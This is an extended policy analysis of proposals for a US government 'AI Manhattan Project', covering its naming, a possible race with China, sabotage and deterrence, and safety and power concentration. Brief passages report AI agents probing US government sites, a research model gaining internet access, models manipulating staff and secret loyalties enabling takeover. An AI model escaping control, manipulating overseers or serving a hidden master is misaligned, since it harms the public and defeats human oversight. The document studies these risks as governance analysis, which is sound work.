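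How much control the government will want depends on what advanced AI turns out to be. One reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles to a full takeover. The analysts replied that the government would probably care about particular uses, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and could control those without owning a company. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, an answer to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if AGI is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products, the armed forces can keep their own uses secret without controlling the whole industry. The government has much more reason to take over AGI if it is a single system that can do anything on command.

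Soft nationalisation therefore makes the two policies harder to separate, but it doesn't justify the label. If support for power plants can lead to control of research, voters and legislators have more reason to ask in advance what conditions come with that support, and they can't learn those conditions from the term "Manhattan Project".

### The wartime project was mostly construction

Wright could defend his use of the phrase by pointing to the original project's spending, only 4% of which went to Los Alamos. Most of the wartime workforce built and ran plants, so a programme of power stations and data centres looks more like the Manhattan Project than a group of physicists does.

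This is a good correction to the popular picture, but the wartime plants were part of the research plan. A factory that separates uranium by one method is of little use for anything else, so when the Military Policy Committee chose which plants to build, it was also choosing which lines of research to follow. A data centre can train almost any kind of model, or run an online shop, so the government can help build one without knowing or caring how its owner will use it. The government also owned Hanford, which DuPont ran for it, whereas companies would own the data centres Wright wants.

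The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that people misread the project as a mad government dash, and that its real lesson is the importance of talent and steady research funding rather than the plants. The immigrant scientists Slotkin mentions support the point about talent. The history gives less support to the point about steady funding, because federal spending on fission was small until 1942 and then rose steeply. Funding universities and basic research may well be the best policy for AI, but the case for it does not depend on the Manhattan Project.

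### Can a vague phrase be useful?

Political coalitions often depend on some vagueness. A senator who wants nuclear power, a general who worries about China and a scientist who needs a supercomputer might all support an "AI Manhattan Project", though each might fail alone. The historian Tooze (2026) dislikes the comparison, but grants in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that a comforting story has some value as a "rallying cry".

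The record only modestly supports this defence. The USCC used the phrase and got no programme. Trump used it for Genesis, but he acted by executive order, so he did not need a coalition of legislators. The CREATE AI Act did not use the phrase and won every vote cast in a House committee. Three cases, one of them a cheap and uncontroversial bill, cannot prove that the label is useless, but they suggest that a coalition can form around a plain description of a policy.

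Vagueness also causes problems when somebody has to write the law. A contract for an AI model has to specify who will own it, which a speech can leave open. If members of the coalition discover only then that they wanted different things, the programme may stall, or officials may settle the question with little public debate.

### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) addresses the wider habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons, a political scientist, argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself. She wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and the language of a wartime race makes that harder to ask for.

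Her discussion of command begins with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of frontier AI companies can also decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A missile could kill many people within half an hour of the order, whereas a released model does its damage later, when other people use it to attack computer networks, for example, or to design a biological weapon. AI companies also offer their models to the public and improve them in response to customer feedback, which no nuclear power has done with its warheads.

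Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

Aschenbrenner's case for a proper chain of command is complicated by the fact that the American nuclear chain also ends with a single person. An infrastructure programme would leave the decision with the companies' chief executives, while a government-run project might just move it to the president, unless Congress wrote other rules. Readers can't tell from the label who would decide, and Gibbons herself cites the USCC's proposal and Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" together as examples of the same way of talking.

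Tooze argues that historical comparisons console people because they already know how the story ended, and he notes that those who invoke the Manhattan Project speak less often of Hiroshima. He objects that AI differs from the bomb in its "political economy", because private fortunes and heavy borrowing drive the work. Cancelling the AI boom could cause a crash, whereas the stock market would not have reacted if Roosevelt had cancelled the bomb in 1943, since hardly anyone knew about it. An infrastructure programme may add to the problem, because public support encourages more private investment and gives more people a stake in continuing.

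In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw on eight decades of nuclear policy to argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international agreements. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better precedent for domestic governance than the Manhattan Project, because it dealt publicly with ownership, secrecy and civilian control.

### Would Apollo or Operation Warp Speed be a better name?

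In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) keep the ambition but propose a programme modelled on Apollo, which they describe as open, civilian and broad, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret, military and narrow. They say the choice is "not merely about branding". Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

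They worry most about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people came to fear it, partly because they associated it with bombs. A secret military AGI project could make people fear AI too. Instead, they propose teaching people to use AI, helping small businesses adopt it, funding neglected lines of research, testing models for safety, collecting national datasets, expanding the energy supply and pursuing diplomacy with China.

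Apollo fits their wish for openness, but it does not describe this list well. It had one goal, to land people on the moon and bring them back, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. Companies built the rockets and spacecraft, but NASA ran the programme. It chose how to reach the moon, approved the designs and owned the hardware. The programme received a DX rating in 1962. By the five features in the table, Apollo was a government-run project without the secrecy. NASA directed its contractors almost as closely as Groves did, so replacing "Manhattan Project" with "Apollo" gives AI companies little reason to feel reassured.

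Operation Warp Speed is closer to what the USCC requested. The first Trump administration began it in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Officials backed several vaccines that used different technologies because they did not know which would work. They paid for some of the research and trials, bought doses before regulators had approved them, and used priority orders to get supplies. Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses. The companies kept their businesses and also sold vaccines abroad.

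The Commission's two named steps, multiyear contracts and priority orders, are close to the tools that Warp Speed used. But the Commission left out two other features of that program. Vaccine makers knew what they had to deliver, and the Food and Drug Administration judged whether their products were safe and effective. There is no agreed test for AGI and no regulator with that role.

Wright's plans more closely resemble the railway grants of the nineteenth century than either programme, since the government would offer land and permits rather than buy a product. Congress gave federal land to private companies, which built the lines and owned them. In return, the railways had to move troops and government freight cheaply, and parts of this condition lasted until the 1940s. But the condition did not let officials run the railways. When President Woodrow Wilson took control of them in December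 1917, he used a separate wartime law, and the government paid the owners for the use of their property.

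## Would a US project win a race with China or provoke one?

American companies are some months ahead of Chinese ones, so a government-run US project would start with a lead. But there is no public evidence that China has a state-run project to build AGI, and an American bid for superintelligence could give Beijing a reason to start one or to sabotage the American effort. How serious these dangers are depends largely on whether the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage.

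### What China is doing

The Chinese government's published targets are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which the country could achieve without AGI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

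The Chinese government has put more money into chips than into AI models. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024 and an AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Both are meant to invest over several years, and both are small compared with private AI investment. Local governments and state banks also support Chinese AI companies, and no reliable public total exists for state spending.

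In a joint report of 20 November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the Chinese government uses policy and capital to spread Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, so that other countries come to depend on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both findings describe a commercial contest for users more than a secret race to AGI.

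In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can mean general-purpose systems such as chatbots as well as AGI. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, as Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025. This makes China look much like the United States, where companies also set their own research goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

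A secret programme is still possible, but it would need many of China's scarce advanced chips. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all kept developing new models.

### China's Manhattan Project for chips

The Chinese programme that most resembles the Manhattan Project is building chip-making equipment. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. EUV machines print the fine circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

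To reverse-engineer the technology, the project recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and that the comparison with the Manhattan Project came from Reuters' sources. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body, oversees the work directly. The effort therefore has the secrecy and central direction of the Manhattan Project, and its goal, a machine that prints working chips, is as clear as the Trinity test was.

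By December 2025, China's prototype EUV machine could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but sources thought 2030 more realistic. A 2026 Reuters report on Euronext said China had begun producing an older kind of machine itself, but that EUV production remained years away.

China can evidently run a secret crash programme, and American export controls gave it a reason to run its chip programme. Beijing wanted to make its own chips long before the controls, so they probably sped up the effort rather than caused it. Even so, the faster effort is some evidence that American pressure can provoke a state-led response.

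### How large is the gap between models?

In July 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a better one's answers.

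These estimates are compatible. Scores bunch together once most models do well on a test, so a gap of a few per cent can still take months to close. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever companies withhold, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos Preview.

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American chips would bring progress forward by about a year. If they are right, a government-run project could more than double the present US lead over China, unless China copied the results or pooled its own chips in response.

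### How Beijing has answered

Chinese officials have responded to American talk of a race by calling for cooperation. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said AI did not belong to the great powers alone and should not slide into confrontation, Sina News reported. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown but also for continued limits on chip sales, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The day before the ministry's reply, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

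Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said afterwards that the two governments had held their first AI Dialogue, planned another round for November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. He wanted "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). When the American summary of the visit used the term "super intelligence", a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

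The USCC had a cooler reception. In July 2026, Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained that the delegation could not arrange many of the meetings it wanted, 观察者网 reported.

China can easily make friendly statements, and it would benefit if they led Washington to relax its chip controls. Still, Beijing did not respond to the American proposals by announcing a rival AGI project.

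### The case for going first

The argument for a US project starts from the prospect of AI doing AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes such a project but explains why it tempts governments. Suppose one system does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A country that reached this stage three months before its rival would be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead by the time the rival got there.

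Such a lead could have great military value. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that is attacked can strike back. If AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike, the leading country could threaten a nuclear power without much fear of retaliation. It might also win without using or attacking nuclear weapons, by disabling a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack. The economic advantage would come from AI agents doing skilled work, so a country with more chips would in effect have more workers.

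Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that those who own superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't." If he is right, the United States must not come second to an authoritarian government, and staying out of the race would not stop China from winning it.

Security is the main reason to have the state do the work. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and companies cannot easily defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened China. Companies also have to let customers use their models, which exposes the models to distillation. A government could keep its best model off the market, vet the staff and use its intelligence agencies to look for spies.

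Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer, because the leading country could use part of it to work on safety. A country nine months ahead could pause for six months and still finish first, whereas one level with its rival would have to choose between safety and winning.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would not let the United States finish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason as follows:

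1. If one state builds a superintelligence and controls it, other states are at its mercy. If it loses control, they are in danger too.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
3. They are able to stop it, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.
4. A state that tries to gain a monopoly must expect its rivals to disable the project first.
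5. Once states understand this, they will hold back.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. Their paper sets out a ladder of possible attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
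| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Defending a US project would be slow and expensive. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that even a government could keep out another superpower's spies. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send their talent abroad. Measures to protect the project's secrets might therefore also slow it down, which weakens the security case for it.

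They picture the project as a compound in the American desert full of chips and scientists. Kuiken had in mind existing companies, whose data centres are in many places. But those data centres are just as visible from space, so the argument does not depend on the project being a desert compound.

#### Detection

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. China might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

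Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. But this also weakens the deterrent, because engineers who mistake an attack for a software fault will fix it and continue training.

#### Effectiveness

Past cases suggest that sabotage delays a determined country without stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Iran kept enriching uranium after the attacks, and North Korea expanded its arsenal. A delay of a few months would matter more in AI if a lead that short could decide the race.

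Governments have also been reluctant to use force. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They draw on a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

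They do not rule out an attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

Events since 2025 have given the theory little support so far. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already described relations between the AI powers, and that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way. Yet companies have kept increasing their spending, and China has publicly offered talks instead of threats. China may have sabotaged American work without anyone noticing. Or perhaps Beijing would see a government project as a bid for dominance but does not see a company selling chatbots that way. In that case, calling the American effort a Manhattan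 Project would itself add to the danger.

#### Stability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race because deterrence slows both sides down. But they warn that better surveillance and cyberdefence could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other's projects only with missiles, and a dispute could turn into a war much more quickly.

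### The trap in the argument for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) object to a race without predicting when superintelligence will arrive. They accept two assumptions behind the case for a US project: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what else follows from these assumptions.

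If both assumptions are true, China would see a US project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each has a problem:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But its power use, construction and supply chains would probably give the project away.
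- China might think it could win, and so prefer to keep racing. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the project's research, China keeps up and the project achieves little, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the system more likely and more damaging. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop ways to control it. An AI strong enough to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman add that even a system under firm control could end democracy in the country that built it by giving a few people overwhelming power.

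They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table uses their illustrative scores, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
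| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table prints the two unequal pairs the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text.)

If p is the probability that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even rather poor inspections could support an agreement.

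The result depends heavily on the scores, though. If holding back alone scored −20 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 72% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone scored 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that only wants to survive has little reason to value victory so highly, but Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced the goal of "global AI dominance".

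Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. If a Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, the United States should go ahead. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%, the United States should not.

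They also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, since the game was designed around such a race.

### Would a lead be decisive?

James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack, which weakens the arguments both for and against the project. But a government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were vulnerable could still use them too soon in a crisis.

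The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years. Germany, the rival that prompted the project, had by 1942 given up on building a bomb during the war. The project also sped up Soviet work on a bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. A lead in AI could grow instead if AI speeds up its own development, which atomic bombs could not do.

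Katzke and Futerman apply their argument only to superintelligence. They think a country could gain from AGI by using it throughout the economy, even if another country built it first. The USCC's staff took a similar view in March 2026 when writing about AI in Chinese factories. If this view is right, the United States would gain less from being first to AGI than the Commission's 2024 proposal implied, but China would also have less reason to attack.

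Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished the project, and that the United States could then pressure China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead this way. The plan might work under a president who made safety a priority, but creating the project would not guarantee such a president.

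### Could the two countries verify an agreement?

Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal other military secrets. It works best when the banned activity looks different from ordinary business and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody yet relies on its product. Satellites could find the sites, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help show what was happening there.

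The growth of commercial AI has made this harder, because companies now build enormous data centres both to train models and to serve customers, so a large site is no longer much of a clue. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on watching data centres might therefore work for years, but it would not work indefinitely.

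Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and neither side could verify that the other was complying. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, and suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. That would protect commercial and military secrets, but both governments would first have to trust the inspector. Katzke and Futerman think a shared understanding of the danger might be enough to enforce a treaty. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

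Either government would also need to know what its own companies were training. The American order of June 2026 is voluntary and covers models that are nearly ready for release, which is too late to stop a dangerous training run.

The dialogue and incident channel that Xie described could help in an emergency, but neither is a form of inspection. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. Such research would make it more likely that whoever first builds superintelligence knows how to control it, although both countries could keep racing.

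## Would one government-run project be safer than several competing companies?

Nobody can say with confidence whether a single project would be safer. It would end the race among American companies and might be easier to guard, but it would also give a few people a great deal of power. The most detailed comparison so far slightly favors keeping several projects, but it relies almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence. Two companies slowed down in 2026 while competing, which is evidence that companies can do so.

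*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if a single project replaced the separate American and allied efforts to build AGI. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI and that calls the piece a rough research note. The single project would work closely with the US government, but the government would not have to own it. The number of projects is a separate matter from who owns them. The government could direct several rival teams, as General Leslie Groves did in the Manhattan Project when he funded several ways of making fissile material, or it could protect one private monopoly.

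### Pressure to cut corners

A company that expects a rival to release a better model first has a reason to spend less time on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found this pressure reflected in Anthropic's safety policy, which let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merged American project would not need such a clause for domestic rivals.

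Forethought expects merging the companies into one project to improve safety less than it might seem. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and the government could pass rules against cutting corners without a merger. Competition also sometimes raises safety standards. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and win customers with safer products when customers can tell the difference.

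Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but outsiders can check another example. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's example may have helped, but OpenAI had also had a summer of incidents with its own agents, and the White House accord had encouraged similar steps.

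A merger would also mean fewer separate attempts to build AGI, and so fewer chances for one to go badly wrong. Suppose five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their system. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so a single project would be safer on this count unless its own risk was higher than that. These numbers are only illustrative. Real companies use similar methods, so their risks are not independent, and merging five companies with exactly the same flaw would not reduce the risk.

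But Forethought thinks a merger could intensify the race with China. It might also slow American work by adding bureaucracy and reducing innovation, which would shorten the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety.

### Protecting models from theft

One project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each, and direct help from intelligence agencies. But Forethought points out that some weak points multiply as a project adds people and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several companies combined. A single project would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep dangerous models from terrorists and small states than from China.

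The evidence supports government help with security more than it supports a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The government could give that help to several companies, or require all of them to meet its standards. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory despite its secrecy, which is a warning against relying on one secret organisation. But a single case can't show whether several rival laboratories would have done better or worse.

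### How a government project could keep the option to stop

A longer lead over China would give a single project more time to pause. But Forethought suspects that politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a project that avoids this problem, drawing partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but she sees one advantage in doing so. The project could set a single list of dangerous capabilities that would require work to stop, and no careless domestic rival would gain by ignoring it.

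Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run in an emergency, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. They would contact one designated person, who would carry out the instruction and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

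A saboteur could abuse the power to order a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request one, with an audit team quickly reviewing each request, but that might be too slow if a system became dangerous within minutes.

The project would also stop at planned checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
- after pre-training, before further training shapes the model's behaviour;
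- before the project's own staff start to use the model, for example to speed up research;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A board of civilian experts would have to approve the next step by more than a simple majority, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the board's membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, with no more than three from one party. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only make recommendations. In 1945, four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, but they were not members and the committee did not have to follow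 their advice.

She would keep the people who estimate risks apart from those who manage them. A separate office would track foreign progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify hurrying. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the programme less cautious. An Energy Department laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, such as chips that block banned computations. An American pause would be hard to sustain without such checks on China.

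Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had promised to win a race would have to accept that pause. Her precedents show that such checks can work in factories, aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers understand most of the ways things fail, but nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

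In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had chosen to pause training that same week, but the head of a government-run project would have answered to a president who opposed slowing down.

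### Can competing companies slow down?

A company can pause despite competition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Condon counted the September halt as OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

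During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The proposal resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, and OpenAI likewise admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The main difference is that her plan has an independent board with legal powers.

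Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing the delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

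However, six weeks without pre-training delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of the delay and of two kinds of waiting period.

| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
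| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. All the figures are forecasts with wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic maintains the policy throughout that period, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, the small effect of the pre-training delay makes sense, because a company that postpones one large training run can still improve its algorithms and run smaller experiments.

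The weaker version of the claim, that companies cannot slow down enough to matter, looks plausible. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and Anthropic delayed one stage of its work for six weeks, but neither decision bound any other company. Both companies have asked for common rules. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, and to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI has proposed shared limits that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

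A single government-run project could stop all American frontier training with one order, which is an advantage over voluntary pauses. But a law could do much the same while leaving the companies separate. Forethought suggests requiring them to get approval from a central body before training significantly more capable AI. The United States has not tried such a law, so the 2026 pauses cannot show how a project would compare with well-regulated companies. Lifland doubts that either would be enough without China's participation. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

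### Concentration of power

Forethought gives this risk the most weight. Competing companies know enough to recognise misconduct at a rival and have a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, so the rest of the world can use those models too. A single project could keep its best models for itself and for officials close to the president. Someone inside it might train a model to secretly serve one person, and fewer outsiders could discover this. In the worst case, a small group could use such systems to seize permanent control of the country.

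The government could reduce the danger by allowing the project only to pre-train and test models. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. Congress could also forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought replies that a government can withdraw such limits, and that a very powerful project might ignore them. Competition is a more reliable check, because a company that keeps its best models to itself loses customers.

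*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether several companies would spread power much better than a single project. It argues that AI could produce massive inequality even with many developers, and that people could still seize power by means such as extortion. One company might also pull far ahead by using AI to automate its own research. To prevent this, Forethought would require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which also counts improvements in algorithms) of its best model. This would require a capable regulator.

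This part of the debate rests almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and remained a democracy, but the comparison is limited. A coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and very advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might be able to replace them.

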